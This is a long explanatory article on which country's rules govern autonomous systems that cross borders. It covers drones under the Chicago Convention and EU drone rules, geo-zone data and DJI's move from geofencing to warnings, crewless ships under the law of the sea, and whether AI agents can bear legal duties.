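# Which country's rules an autonomous system should follow when it crosses borders

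## What it means for a country's rules to apply to a moving machine

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a human directing each one. Drones, self-driving cars and crewless ships can work this way, as can AI agents, which are software that acts through computers, for example by browsing, buying or sending messages. Any of them can pass from one country's rules into another's in the middle of a task, and the two sets of rules may differ or conflict. Lawyers address this problem using two bodies of law that long predate these machines. The international law of jurisdiction concerns a state's authority over people, things and events. The conflict of laws, also called private international law, determines which country's private law a court applies to a case linked to several countries.

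### Four border crossings

The St. Marys River runs between Michigan and Ontario, and a drone inspecting its shipping channel could cross the border several times in one flight. DroneLife (2025) reported on a project to develop Chippewa County, on the American bank, as a place to test drone operations near the border. American permission does not cover flights on the Canadian side. The testing organisation NUAIR obtained a special certificate from Canada in 2023 to fly American drones with American pilots in Ontario, according to Air101 (2024).

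In April 2026 RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised, software that steers the car while the driver watches. RDW classes it as driver assistance, not self-driving. The approval at first applied only in the Netherlands, so a driver leaving the country would probably have to switch the software off at the border, according to heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*. Other EU states could recognise the Dutch approval, but each had to decide for itself (Electrek, 2026). Belgium approved the software on 11 June. Tesla said the same day that the software could stay on across a border if both countries had approved it, according to Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now Works Across European Borders* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog. A driver going from the Netherlands into Belgium therefore had to take over manually at the border in May but not in late June.

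Reach Remote 1 is a 24-metre crewless vessel that inspects gas infrastructure between Britain and Norway. It flies the Norwegian flag, takes its remote commands from Norway, and in 2026 became the first vessel of its kind to enter a British port when it sailed into Aberdeen, according to Offshore Source's *Norwegian-Flagged USV Make History in UK Port* (2026). Britain accepted its Norwegian certificate because the international principles behind it matched British guidance so closely that new checks would mostly have repeated the old ones, according to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026). The technology would also allow the control room to be in a third country, such as Poland, in which case three states would have a claim on the same voyage.

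Suppose a user in Lyon asks an AI agent to sell an inherited collection of Nazi medals on an American auction site. The sale is lawful in the United States, but French law forbids exhibiting and selling such objects. CADE's *Jurisdiction* recounts a similar dispute from the early years of the web, though it involved no AI agent. Yahoo ran an auction site from the United States, and a French court required the company to identify visitors from France and block their access to the offending pages.

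### The three powers in the word "jurisdiction"

Jurisdiction covers three separate powers. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, takes the definitions from the Restatement (Fourth), a 2018 summary of American foreign relations law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law to them, particularly through courts. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel compliance. Lawyers distinguish these powers because different limits apply to each.

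One state usually holds all three, so the distinction is rarely noticeable in everyday life. The fourteenth-century jurist Baldus wrote that jurisdiction and territory go together like mist and a swamp, but territory became the dominant basis for jurisdiction only in the sixteenth century (Ryngaert, *Jurisdiction*, 2014). Under earlier systems, people often carried the law of their tribe or community wherever they went. A ship still carries the law of its flag state in a similar way.

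The crewless ship shows how these powers can be split between states. Suppose Reach Remote 1's operator moved the control room to Gdańsk, and the ship then hit a quay in Aberdeen because the person at the console had fallen asleep. Norway, as the flag state, makes rules for the ship and might want to limit the hours of those who steer it. A Scottish court can judge the harbour's claim for the broken quay. But the console, the logbooks and the person who fell asleep are in Poland, and without Polish consent no Norwegian or British officer may enter the room, take the records or arrest anyone. Each of the three states has some of every power (Britain also makes rules for ships in its own waters, and Poland for workplaces on its own soil), but here the power that matters at each step lies with a different state.

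Even Norway's authority to make rules for the control room is open to dispute. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a flag state to exercise jurisdiction over its ships and their crews, and most scholars assume that this duty extends to remote control centres. Halog and Margat (2025), in *Exercising Flag State Jurisdiction over Land-Based Remote Operation Centres*, disagree, because the relevant part of the convention applies to the sea and the operators work on land. They add that even if the majority were right, inspections would be difficult in practice. The flag state's inspectors can board a conventional ship when it sails home, but the control room stays in the host state, so they would always need that state's permission to inspect it.

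A state may not use its power on another state's territory unless a treaty or custom permits it, but it has much more freedom to make laws about events abroad and apply them in its own courts. The Permanent Court of International Justice set out this distinction in the 1927 *Lotus* case, after Turkey had prosecuted a French officer over a collision on the high seas. Later practice has somewhat narrowed the freedom to regulate events abroad. The Restatement (Fourth) requires a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates, usually based on territory, nationality, the state's security or a crime of concern to all states. Ryngaert regrets that the drafters did not define the phrase further, and wonders whether a payment between foreigners has a genuine connection to the United States merely because it clears in dollars through an American bank.

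The law of jurisdiction also has no firm rule for ranking two genuine connections. The 1987 Restatement held that international law forbids a state to regulate where doing so would be unreasonable given other states' interests. The 2018 Restatement found too little state practice to support a duty to weigh interests case by case, and kept reasonableness only as a way of interpreting American statutes. Ryngaert also doubts that custom imposes such a duty, but would base the limit on general principles such as non-intervention and proportionality. As things stand, French and American rules can both apply to the sale of the medals.

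### Why private law crosses borders more easily than public law

Private law governs how people and companies deal with one another, including contracts, property and compensation for harm. Public law governs how they deal with the state, including crimes, taxes, licences and safety regulation. Courts treat foreign private law very differently from foreign public law.

In a private dispute with foreign links, the court looks for a connecting factor, a fact that ties the case to a country's law, such as the place of an accident, the registration of a ship, or a choice of law in the parties' contract. If that factor ties the case to another country, the judge applies that country's law. A Scottish court can award damages under Norwegian law without infringing Scotland's sovereignty. Connecting factors work best for things with an obvious location. For AI systems, *Legal Alignment for Safe and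 Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists the locations of the system's operations, its servers, its developer, deployer or user, and the people it affects. For a single task, these locations can be spread across half a dozen countries.

Courts mostly refuse to enforce another country's public law. In *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP (in special administration) and others* (2023), Denmark's tax authority sued in London over 4,590 applications for refunds of dividend tax, on which it had paid out about £1.44 billion. It alleged that the applicants had never owned the shares or paid the tax. The defendants answered that an English court may not enforce another state's tax law. The UK Supreme Court agreed that English courts will not enforce a foreign state's penal, revenue or other public law, either directly or through a claim presented as something else. Collecting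 a tax is an exercise of sovereign power, which a state does not have in another state's territory. But the court let the case proceed because, on Denmark's account, nobody had owed any tax, and Denmark was suing as the victim of a fraud, as a private person could have done.

The judgment draws on the legal scholar F. A. Mann for a test, which is whether an individual could equally well hold the right in question. A state can sue abroad for the cost of repairing its ship after a collision, but not for a penalty. Applied to drones, the test would let Canada sue in London for damage that a British company's drone did to a government building, but not for the fine for flying without a certificate.

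A court that refuses to enforce a foreign public law may still *recognise* it, for example by taking into account that a flight was illegal where it took place when deciding a contract claim about that flight. Treaties can also allow enforcement, and many do for tax debts. The judges, following a leading textbook, called the principle of non-enforcement almost universal for penal and tax laws. Its application to safety regulation is more open to argument, because English law would treat such regulation as "other public law", where the court asks whether the foreign state is asserting a sovereign right.

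One country's rules can therefore rarely govern a whole journey. Suppose American rules alone governed a drone flying from Michigan to Ontario. American inspectors could not act over Ontario, and Canadian courts would be unlikely to collect an American fine. Nobody in Canada could enforce the rules governing the aircraft overhead, so the arrangement would need Canada's consent. Reach Remote 1, for example, sailed into British waters on a Norwegian certificate because British officials chose to accept it. The drone's operator and its customer can choose New York law for their entire delivery contract, but that choice cannot change the rules of Canadian airspace.

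### The question before the act and the question after the harm

People who ask which law applies to a machine abroad may want to know which rules its operator must obey at each point on a planned trip, or which country's law a judge must use to decide a claim, perhaps years after an accident.

An operator often has to follow several countries' rules at once, because every state with a genuine connection can impose its own rules and penalties. The safe course is to satisfy all of them. A court, however, has to decide each disputed issue under one particular law. Rules of conduct and rules of liability need not come from the same state. For example, a Dutch driver in Belgium must keep to the Belgian speed limit, but if a Dutch passenger is hurt, Dutch law may determine the compensation.

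Confusing the two questions could cause real trouble for AI agents. Kolt and colleagues suggest that an AI system work out the applicable jurisdiction before it acts, using location data, information about the user and any agreement that names a law, with principles drawn from the conflict of laws. They acknowledge that this is harder when third parties are affected. The deeper problem is that those principles mainly determine which private law governs a dispute. By applying them, the agent in the medal sale could conclude that California's contract law governs the bargain with the buyer. But the user in Lyon is still bound by the French penal code, which an agent built to stop after finding one applicable law would miss.

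### Who bears the duties

Legal duties today fall on the people and companies that make, own or operate the machine. NUAIR received the Canadian certificate. Tesla had to get its software through more than a year and a half of Dutch testing, and RDW holds the driver responsible while the software runs. A ship's owner is responsible for its registration and certificates. O'Keefe (2025) writes in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that the law imposes duties on persons, AI agents are not persons, and demanding that they follow the law is at present like demanding it of cows.

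O'Keefe would like to change this by placing duties on AI agents directly, without necessarily giving them rights. In a longer law review article, O'Keefe and co-authors (2025) concede that this would significantly change what the law counts as an actor. The alternative is a fiction under which an agent "breaks the law" if a human who did the same thing would have broken it. O'Keefe grants that the fiction is easy to adopt but expects it to become harder to apply as agents do things no human can, such as copying themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once. Borders add another difficulty, because the imaginary human has to be placed in some country, and whether the act is illegal may depend on which one.

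For now, "the drone broke Canadian law" is shorthand for a breach by its operator or someone else responsible for it. This complicates enforcement because Canada can seize a drone that lands in Ontario, but the operator, their licence and their bank account may all be in Michigan.

### The candidate principles

Five principles could settle which rules govern.

- **The law of the place** subjects a system to the rules of the territorial state, the one whose land, waters or airspace it is in at the moment.
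- **The law of the state of registration** lets a ship, aircraft or vehicle carry the rules of the state that registered it, which for a ship is the flag state.
- **Recognition of a foreign approval** leaves the territorial state in charge but has it accept another state's test in place of its own, an arrangement known as mutual recognition when it runs both ways.
- **The law of the place where effects are felt** allows a state to regulate conduct abroad that has, in the Restatement's words as H2O's *Territorial Principle* reproduces them, "a substantial effect within its territory".
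- **The parties' own choice** lets those who make a contract name the law that governs it, within whatever limits the public law of the states concerned imposes.

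## The law of the place: drones and national airspace

NUAIR needed a Canadian certificate for its flights over Ontario because the *Chicago Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944) recognises that every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its land and territorial waters. Drones are therefore an easy test for the law of the place. Apart from disputed territory, each piece of national airspace belongs to one state, and a drone's coordinates show which state's airspace it is in. If applying the law of the place to drones still causes problems, the cause must be something other than doubt about where the drone is.

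### Permission to enter

Under the Chicago Convention, a private pilot may fly a small crewed aeroplane into another contracting state without asking permission first, although that state can order the aeroplane to land. Article 8 allows a pilotless aircraft to fly over another contracting state only with that state's "special authorization" and on the terms it sets. Each state also promises to control pilotless flights so that they do not endanger civil aircraft.

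The phrase "without a pilot" is usually read as "without a pilot on board", which includes a drone that someone steers from the ground. Remote-controlled aircraft existed by the First World War, and the drafters knew of them. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that the convention created, follows this reading in its rules of the air. Under *Appendix 4. Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, an international flight needs authorisation from the state of take-off and special authorisation from every other state on the route. States may grant this special authorisation through agreements with one another, so not every flight needs a separate permit.

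A drone in another country's airspace must obey that country's rules. The country must apply its navigation rules equally to the aircraft of all contracting states. It may close areas for military reasons or public safety, but must send descriptions of them to the other states and to ICAO. It may also prohibit cameras on aircraft over its territory, which matters more now that most small drones carry one. These rules cover only civil aircraft. A police, customs or military drone needs a separate agreement before it crosses a border.

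The state of registration still issues the certificate of airworthiness and the pilot's licence, which other states must recognise if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. It also licenses the radio equipment, but the use of that equipment must follow the rules of the state the aircraft is flying over. When a pilot steers a drone by radio, these radio rules apply to the drone's controls.

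### Two states enforcing one state's rules

Article 12 of the Chicago Convention also requires the state of registration to ensure that aircraft carrying its nationality mark obey the local rules of flight wherever they are. The territorial state has the same duty for every aircraft in its airspace. Both states undertake to ensure that violators are prosecuted. Another treaty, the Tokyo Convention, covers crimes on board. Over the high seas, where there is no territorial state, the rules made under the Chicago Convention apply.

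If an American-registered aircraft breaks a Canadian rule over Ontario, the United States has to enforce that rule against the operator in Michigan, whom Canadian officers cannot reach. In principle, this closes the enforcement gap that a pure law of the place would leave.

Practice seems less complete. Chunyu Ding, an ICAO legal official, told a Caribbean seminar that states should define penalties specifically for breaches of the rules of the air and develop enforcement procedures, as Caribbean Focus reported. This advice suggests that some states have not yet done so. An ICAO task force has reviewed a survey of how states carry out Article 12 and begun work on a web tool for states to exchange information. In October 2026 ICAO's Legal Committee supported launching the tool and endorsed guidance documents, but stressed that none of this binds states, according to Thome's *ICAO prepares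 international legal framework for transformative changes in civil aviation* (2026). The committee also saw a need for more work on how the convention applies to pilotless aircraft, so that national rules do not fragment.

Small drones fit Article 12 badly. An aircraft takes its nationality from the state that registers it, and Article 12 makes that state responsible abroad for aircraft "carrying its nationality mark". For most drones, EU rules register the operator rather than the aircraft. A camera drone under these rules has an operator's number but no nationality mark, so on a literal reading, no state of registration is responsible for it when it crosses a border.

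### ICAO's standards for international flights

ICAO has spent years writing common standards for remotely piloted aircraft. In 2024 its Council adopted a new Part IV of Annex 6 to the convention, the last of what ICAO called the basic building blocks. An operator flying internationally now needs a remote pilot licence, a certificate of airworthiness and an operator certificate much like an airline's.

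An ICAO standard becomes "effective" once the time for member states to reject it has run out, and later "applicable", when states should be putting it into practice. Part IV became effective in July 2024 and becomes applicable on 26 November 2026, according to Uniting Aviation's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*. States can still depart from a standard if they notify ICAO. Airservices Australia's *Differences from ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices and Procedures* (2026), which took effect in May, already covers Part IV.

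The new rules apply to few of the drones now flying. ICAO's *Annex 6* covers remotely piloted aircraft certified under the convention's airworthiness annex, and Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO RPAS panel approves Annex 6 Part IV* describes provisions for controlled airspace and controlled aerodromes. The rules would cover a large cargo aircraft flying between airports but not an ordinary small drone inspecting a bridge. Even the cargo operator still needs special authorisation from each state under Article 8, although those states can now all ask for the same documents.

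In March 2026 ICAO was still finalising other provisions of the framework, covering interception, control-link procedures, aerodromes and "detect and avoid" (the ability to notice other aircraft and keep clear of them), according to Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO "agrees foundational principles of RPAS integration"* (2026). All of these standards assume a remote pilot. An aircraft that flew itself without a remote pilot would need Article 8 permission like any other drone, but it is unclear whether an operator certificate written for remotely piloted aircraft would fit it.

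### One inspection flight under the EU rules

Inside the EU, Regulation 2019/947 sets common rules for much of what Article 8 leaves to individual permits. It sorts drone flights into three categories, which EUR-Lex's *Unmanned aircraft* summarises. "Open" flights need no authorisation or declaration beforehand. "Specific" flights usually need authorisation from a national authority. "Certified" flights require certification of both the drone and the operator.

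Suppose a Dutch company wants to inspect the power line from Doetinchem, in the Netherlands, to Wesel, in Germany, with a drone that flies out of its pilot's sight. This is a "specific" flight, so the company first assesses the risks and applies to the Dutch authority for an operational authorisation under Article 12 of the regulation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has made this easier with a ready-made risk assessment for inspecting power lines and railways beyond the pilot's sight, announced in *Drone guidance extended and updated to support safe drone operations* (2022).

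The Dutch authorisation does not by itself allow the company to fly the drone in Germany. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947, Article 13* (2019), in its original wording, the company sends the German authority a copy of the authorisation and the locations of the flight. It also updates its safety measures where German airspace, terrain, population or climate requires it. The German authority must assess these "without undue delay" and, if satisfied, send confirmation to the company and the Dutch authority. The company may then start flying there. The Dutch authority records the updated measures for Germany in its own authorisation.

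The German authority therefore has a narrower job than the Dutch one. It judges whether the measures suit the place, and Article 13 does not require it to re-examine the company's training or the drone's design. The article sets no deadline in days and no procedure for a refusal, but the company cannot fly on the German side without the German authority's confirmation. For some "specific" flights, the operator files a declaration at home instead of applying for an authorisation. The operator then only has to send the second state a copy of the declaration and the home authority's confirmation that the declaration is complete.

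Article 15 also lets each state define geographical zones in its airspace where it eases, restricts or bans drone flights for reasons of safety, security, privacy or the environment. EASA's *Geo-Zones* explains that states can mark zones red where drones may not fly and yellow where they need prior authorisation, for example near airports, hospitals or nuclear plants. A zone may apply only during a concert or football match, or set an altitude limit below the 120 metres normally allowed for "open" flights. When the Dutch company's drone crosses into Germany, its approval remains valid, but it needs a map of the German zones.

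### From the official map to the drone

Article 15 also requires states to publish their zones in a common digital format. In its 2022 decision, EASA named ED-269 as that format. ED-269 is a specification from EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation electronics, which also has a newer one, ED-318. A file in either format gives software each zone's boundaries, its upper and lower limits, and the times when it applies. Some road authorities are now trying to publish traffic rules for cars in a similar way.

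A European standard, EN 4709-003:2026, covers how the drone uses the file. iTeh Standards' *Aerospace series* dates its publication to March 2026 and reproduces part of a December 2020 draft. In the draft, a data service supplies the zones, and the drone or its ground station loads them before the flight. The software then compares the drone's position with the zone boundaries and alerts the pilot to an actual or imminent breach. Where several restrictions overlap, it applies the strictest. It also warns the pilot when the surrounding airspace is about to close, ideally early enough to leave or land.

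Geo-awareness alerts the pilot to a restricted zone, and the pilot decides what to do. Geofencing uses the same data but automatically manoeuvres the drone to keep it out of the zone. EU product rules require geo-awareness in the drone classes that the standard covers and make geofencing optional. Carrier Management (2018) reported that EASA replaced its proposal for geofencing with one for warnings in 2018. EASA's guidance for pilots, however, treats "geo fencing" as another name for geo-awareness.

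The draft standard leaves much to the pilot. A pilot with permission to enter a zone can switch off its alarm for the rest of the flight by declaring the permit, and the software logs the declaration. The screen must show the time of the last update. If the software has no zones for the drone's current position, it displays "No UGZ data available" (UGZ is the abbreviation for these zones). The draft sets no requirement for the reliability or availability of the function as a whole, which suggests that it was not meant to be the main barrier between a drone and an airport.

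### Which countries publish usable zones

All of this depends on countries publishing their drone geo zones in a file that software can read. DroneTrake, which sells services to professional drone operators, surveyed 30 European countries and last checked its results on 7 September 2026. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Just eleven European countries publish UAS geo zone information in correct format*, 11 publish a file that others may build into their software, 4 publish one but don't give permission to use it, and 14 publish none.

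| Zone file | EU members | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Published and usable | Bulgaria, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Portugal, Sweden | Switzerland |
| Published, use withheld | Austria, Denmark, Germany, Spain | none |
| No file | Belgium, Croatia, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Poland | Albania, Bosnia, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Montenegro, Norway, Serbia |

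These groups add up to 29, so one of the 30 countries is missing. Seven EU members, including France, appear in no group. The total of 14 makes the EU's record look worse than it is, because eight of the 14 countries are outside the Union. Of the 20 EU members in the table, 14 publish a file and ten allow its use. DroneTrake has a commercial interest in showing that zone data are hard to find, but it names each country and describes what it found, so anyone can check.

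Countries differ widely in how they publish their drone zones. Finland offers all 731 of its zones in a single download without registration, though the page is only in Finnish. Luxembourg's Direction de l'Aviation Civile (2022) published a file that is updated from the national map every five minutes, under a licence that waives all rights. Czechia has declared its boundary files legally binding, so its interactive map is for viewing only. Italy maintains its zones carefully but publishes them as pages of coordinates, on a portal whose terms forbid redistributing the information. Its machine interface requires accreditation.

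For the flight from Doetinchem to Wesel, a software company could build the Dutch zones into its product but would need further permission to include the German ones. DroneTrake argues that operators end up trusting commercial apps whose data is of uncertain origin. One such app, 120mAGL, advertises official data from 21 European countries and warns on the same page that its zones may not match the actual restrictions on drones.

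The survey seems to conflict with an announcement by EASA and the Chinese company DJI, a leading drone maker. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA and DJI collaborate to improve awareness*, the announcement referred to the "full availability" of national zone maps from January 2026. Both accounts could be true, because a state may let people view a map without letting every company download the data, and a large manufacturer may be able to obtain the data by arrangement. In that case, a DJI drone would receive a state's rules more easily than a small competitor's drone flying in the same place.

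### DJI's change from blocking to warning

DJI introduced geofencing in 2013, when official rules for consumer drones were sparse. Its drones would not take off in no-fly zones set by the company, such as those around airports or prisons, unless DJI issued an unlocking licence. These private restrictions applied in addition to the law of the country where the drone was flying, and the two did not always match.

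DJI has since withdrawn that layer. In January 2024 it replaced blocking with warnings in the UK and several EU countries, starting with those whose official maps met the technical standards (DJI, 2025). It counted Belgium among them, though DroneTrake later found no file for that country. DJI made the same change in the United States on 13 January 2025 and in the remaining EU countries that month. The change applied in all other markets from 17 November 2025, according to DroneDJ's *DJI's global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025). DJI drones there now warn pilots about sensitive areas and let them decide whether to fly.

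DJI gave several reasons. Regulators hold the operator responsible, and in over a decade none had required geofencing. American pilots could get approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) almost instantly through an automated system, but then had to wait for DJI to review a separate application. This delay was a serious problem for emergency services. DJI had also based its airport zones on ICAO's general design standards for aerodromes, so they did not always match the FAA's map.

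Critics in the United States replied that DJI was abandoning a major safety measure, and many suspected retaliation for the US government's hostility to the company. DJI denied this and pointed to Europe, where it said a year of warnings had produced "no evidence of increased risk", though it published no figures to support that claim. The critics' safety argument does not depend on DJI's motives. A block stops a careless pilot who would ignore a warning, and a fine deters only people who think about it beforehand.

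DroneDJ reports that a pilot whose DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles received 14 days in prison and a $156,000 fine. The crash shows the limits of both approaches. It happened on 9 January 2025, four days before the American change, so the old system had not prevented it either.

DJI has the better argument about whose rules govern. A manufacturer's block applies one company's view of the law in every country, even to flights that the territorial state has approved. The remedy for careless pilots would be a block that uses the state's own zones and lifts when the state grants permission. The EU may move in this direction. After drone sightings closed airports in 2025, the European Commission called for new no-fly zones and tighter registration, according to Delany's *EU eyes tighter registration, no-fly zones to tackle drone threats* (2026). The plan also aims for geofencing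 that blocks flights near sensitive sites, according to *EU unveils drone security plan to tighten registration*, a summary by the aggregator Particle News. DroneXL (2026) reported that EASA has since drafted rules that would lower the weight threshold for mandatory registration from 250 to 100 grams.

### A drone that drifts across a border

Suppose a surveyor in northern Finland loses the radio link to a drone, and the wind carries the drone into Norway. Norwegian rules apply as soon as it crosses the border. The Chicago Convention requires aircraft to comply with a state's rules "upon entering" its territory, and Article 8 has no exception for accidents. Norway's ability to punish the surveyor, however, depends on whether the offence in Norwegian law requires intent or carelessness.

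EASA requires operators to report such a "fly-away" to the aviation authority of the country where they are operating, and to air traffic control if they had permission to fly near a controlled airport. The guidance does not cover a drone that has left that country. The surveyor would be wise to call both countries' aviation authorities, since Norway's has the more urgent need to know.

Norway could not usefully order the drone to land, because nobody is in control of it. It could only wait for the drone to come down or bring it down. In September 2026 Italian fighter jets on a NATO mission shot down a drone over Lithuania that had apparently come from Belarus, according to Associated Press' *EU chief von der Leyen calls for EU security mechanism* (2026). If that drone was military, the convention did not protect it. But a radar operator may not be able to tell a stray survey drone from a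 hostile one, so an accidental crossing is more dangerous than the law alone would suggest.

The drone's software would be of little help. Geo-awareness gives no warning of a national border, because a border is not itself a zone. DroneTrake found no working Norwegian file to load. With only the Finnish file on board, software that followed the 2020 draft would report over Norway that it had no zone data, and a surveyor who had lost the link might never receive that message. Onboard geofencing could still turn the drone back at a boundary the operator had drawn in advance, if the drone could still determine its position. EASA notes that fly-aways also happen when the satellite signal fails, and then the only protection is to have stayed well away from the border.

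### A drone with an outdated map

Suppose the inspection drone is halfway to Wesel when the German authorities close the airspace ahead because of a chemical fire. The convention allows a state to do this with immediate effect. But the draft standard assumes that zones need no update during a flight, so the drone is still using the file it loaded that morning and flies into the closed area without any alert.

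The flight still breaches German rules. EASA expects the pilot to get current zone information and comply with it before and during each flight, and the operator to keep the drone's geo-awareness system up to date. The pilot therefore has to monitor a source other than the drone's own map. Official data is also updated at different speeds. Switzerland refreshes its file every day, which is quick enough for a new nature reserve but could be many hours too slow for a fire.

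Article 15 obliges EU states to publish their drone zones but gives the operator no defence if they do not. When a state has not published a zone in usable form, it would be fairer to keep the prohibition in force and take the missing file into account when setting the penalty. Holding the operator to such a zone seems harsh, but excusing the operator would be worse for people on the ground, since a state's failure to maintain a file would then allow drones to fly over its hospitals and airports if their software had no record of them.

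All these duties assume a pilot who is watching and can act on a warning. Geo-awareness in its present form is useless for a drone that flies with nobody at the controls, because nobody is there to read the alert. The designer has to decide in advance what the drone does at the edge of a zone, when its data are old, and when it has no data.

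## The law of the flag: ships and aircraft that carry their state's law with them

A ship stays mostly under the same law throughout a voyage, whereas a drone comes under new rules at every border. The ship's flag state decides how owners must build, equip and crew it, and the states it passes can add only certain rules. This suits ships because they spend much of their time in waters that no state owns, where there is no local law to follow. The arrangement relies on the flag state's control over the people who run the ship, who until recently were on board.

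### One voyage under the law of the sea

A hypothetical crewless freighter, larger than Reach Remote 1, is registered in Norway and steered from a control room in Gdańsk. It carries frozen fish from Bergen to Zeebrugge in Belgium, passing through Dutch waters. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) governs each stage of the trip.

The freighter is Norwegian because Norway entered it in a register. Under Article 91, each state sets its own conditions for registration, but there must be a "genuine link" between the state and the ship, which the convention does not define. The law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper warns in *Act now, not later* that the link becomes complicated when the control centre is in another jurisdiction. Norway would certainly have less practical control over the ship in that case, but the registration would probably stand. In the *Saiga* case of 1999, the International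 Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that the purpose of requiring a genuine link is to make flag states carry out their duties, and that other states cannot challenge a registration because the link is missing.

Article 92 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives a ship's flag state exclusive jurisdiction over it on the high seas, with exceptions for cases such as piracy. The North Sea has no high seas, because the economic zones of the surrounding states cover all of it, but Article 58 extends the same rule to those zones, apart from matters such as fishing and pollution. A Danish patrol boat therefore cannot stop a foreign freighter 40 miles off Jutland merely because nobody is aboard.

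In return, Article 94 obliges Norway to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over the freighter. Norway must ensure that a qualified master and officers are in charge and that the crew is "appropriate in qualification and numbers". It is debatable whether a crew of zero can be appropriate. Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, argues that the convention does not make legal command depend on being on the bridge, although its drafters had conventional ships in mind. On this view, the test is whether the flag state's arrangements produce qualified and effective control. The article's wording supports this, since it requires a master in charge but does not say where the master must be.

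The freighter enters the territorial sea when it comes within 12 nautical miles of the Dutch coast. Article 17 gives ships of all states a right of innocent passage there. Article 18 requires the passage to be continuous and expeditious, though a ship may stop to help people in danger. Article 19 treats passage as innocent so long as it does not harm the peace, good order or security of the coastal state. The Netherlands may make rules for passing ships on traffic, pollution, undersea cables and customs, and the freighter must obey them. It is therefore subject to Dutch traffic rules and Norwegian crewing rules at the same time.

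Zeebrugge's harbour is part of Belgium's internal waters, which foreign ships have no general right to enter unless they are in distress. Belgium can set its own conditions of entry, including rules on crewing and design. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, for example, a 1990 US statute began phasing single-hulled tankers out of American ports before any international rule required it. Belgium could likewise turn away every ship without a crew, just as Britain could have refused Reach Remote 1.

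### Crewing rules for a ship without a crew

The Netherlands has less freedom than Belgium to regulate the freighter, because the ship is only passing through Dutch waters. Under Article 21(2), a coastal state's rules for passing ships may not cover their "design, construction, manning or equipment" unless they give effect to "generally accepted international rules or standards". A ship can slow down when it crosses a boundary, but it can't change its hull or add crew there, so few ships could sail along a foreign coast if every coastal state set its own requirements on these points.

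This stops the Netherlands from demanding a crew on the freighter just because Dutch officials would feel safer with one. But the exception could still allow a Dutch crewing requirement, since the accepted international standards assume that people are on board. The STCW Convention, the treaty on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, requires the officer of the watch to be physically present on the bridge or in "a directly associated location" such as the chartroom. The collision regulations require a lookout by sight and hearing. A Dutch law against ships with empty bridges would arguably only give effect to these rules.

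Norway could argue that the safety treaties let a flag state accept equivalent arrangements, and that Article 24 forbids coastal states from imposing requirements that in practice deny innocent passage. This argument holds only if watching a screen in Gdańsk is equivalent to standing on the bridge, and the convention gives neither state final authority to decide that. As long as the only binding watchkeeping rule requires an officer on board, the treaty text supports the Dutch position more strongly.

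### The *Lotus* collision and the rule that replaced it

A similar dispute between flag states arose in criminal law a century ago. In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* struck the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas in the Aegean, and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer of the watch, and a court sentenced him to 80 days in prison and a fine. France argued that only the flag state of the officer's ship could try him.

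The Permanent Court of International Justice split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The majority treated the *Boz-Kourt* much like Turkish territory, so they considered the French officer's mistake to have taken effect in Turkey. Both countries were thus relying on the law of the flag, which gave France authority over the ship where the mistake happened and Turkey authority over the ship where people died.

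The result alarmed the shipping industry, because a watch officer could be prosecuted in the other ship's home country. A 1952 treaty reversed it, and the present rule is in Article 97 of the law of the sea convention. After a collision on the high seas, only the flag state or the state of the person's nationality may bring criminal or disciplinary proceedings against the master or anyone else "in the service of the ship". Only the flag state may order the ship detained, even for an investigation.

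### Crimes on board aircraft

A comparable rule for aircraft came later. In 1950 a New York judge found that a passenger had assaulted the pilot on a flight from Puerto Rico, but had to let the passenger go because the statute on crimes at sea covered vessels but not aircraft. The Tokyo Convention of 1963 closed such gaps by giving the state of registration jurisdiction over offences on board and requiring it to establish that jurisdiction in its own law.

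Article 4 of the convention bars other states from interfering with an aircraft in flight in order to prosecute a crime on board. It lifts the bar in five cases:

- The offence has effects on the territory of the state that wants to act.
- The offender or the victim is its national or permanent resident.
- The offence is against its security.
- The offence breaks its rules on the flight or manoeuvre of aircraft.
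- It must act to meet an obligation under a multilateral treaty.

These exceptions are wide, and the convention does not displace criminal jurisdiction that states already have under national law. A protocol in force since 2020 gives additional powers to the state where the aircraft lands and the state of its operator. Registration therefore mostly excludes other states' jurisdiction over a ship on the high seas, while for an aircraft it mainly ensures that at least one state can prosecute.

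These rules help little with drones, because the Tokyo Convention covers acts by a person on board and a drone has nobody on board. A remote pilot who deliberately flies a drone into a crowd acts in the country where the controls are, which may not be the country where people are injured. The treaty gives the state of registration no special claim to prosecute, though the Chicago Convention still obliges that state to police its aircraft abroad.

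### The 2026 code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has written rules for ships that sail without a crew. Its Maritime Safety Committee adopted them on 22 May 2026, according to Hill Dickinson's *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping* (2026). IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* took effect on 1 July. It is voluntary, and nearly every provision is worded as what people "should" do.

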